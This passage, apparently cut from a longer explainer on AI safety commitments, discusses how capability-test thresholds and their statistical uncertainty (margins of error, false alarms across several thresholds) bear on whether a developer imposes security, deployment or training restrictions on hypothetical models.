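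Under these commitments, the expensive model would need protection against theft but not restrictions on ordinary customers, since it scores 48% at $130. But with only 100 tasks, that score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a cautious developer would test the model on more tasks or apply the restrictions anyway. The learning model would need limits on further training, and probably the other protections too if ordinary customers could supply the fifty examples.

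Adding thresholds also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing each of four thresholds by luck, and the results are independent, it has about a 19% chance of crossing at least one. Results from the same model would usually be related, which would lower the figure. A developer could respond to a narrow crossing by running a larger test before imposing permanent restrictions, as long as temporary safeguards stayed in place until the results came in.
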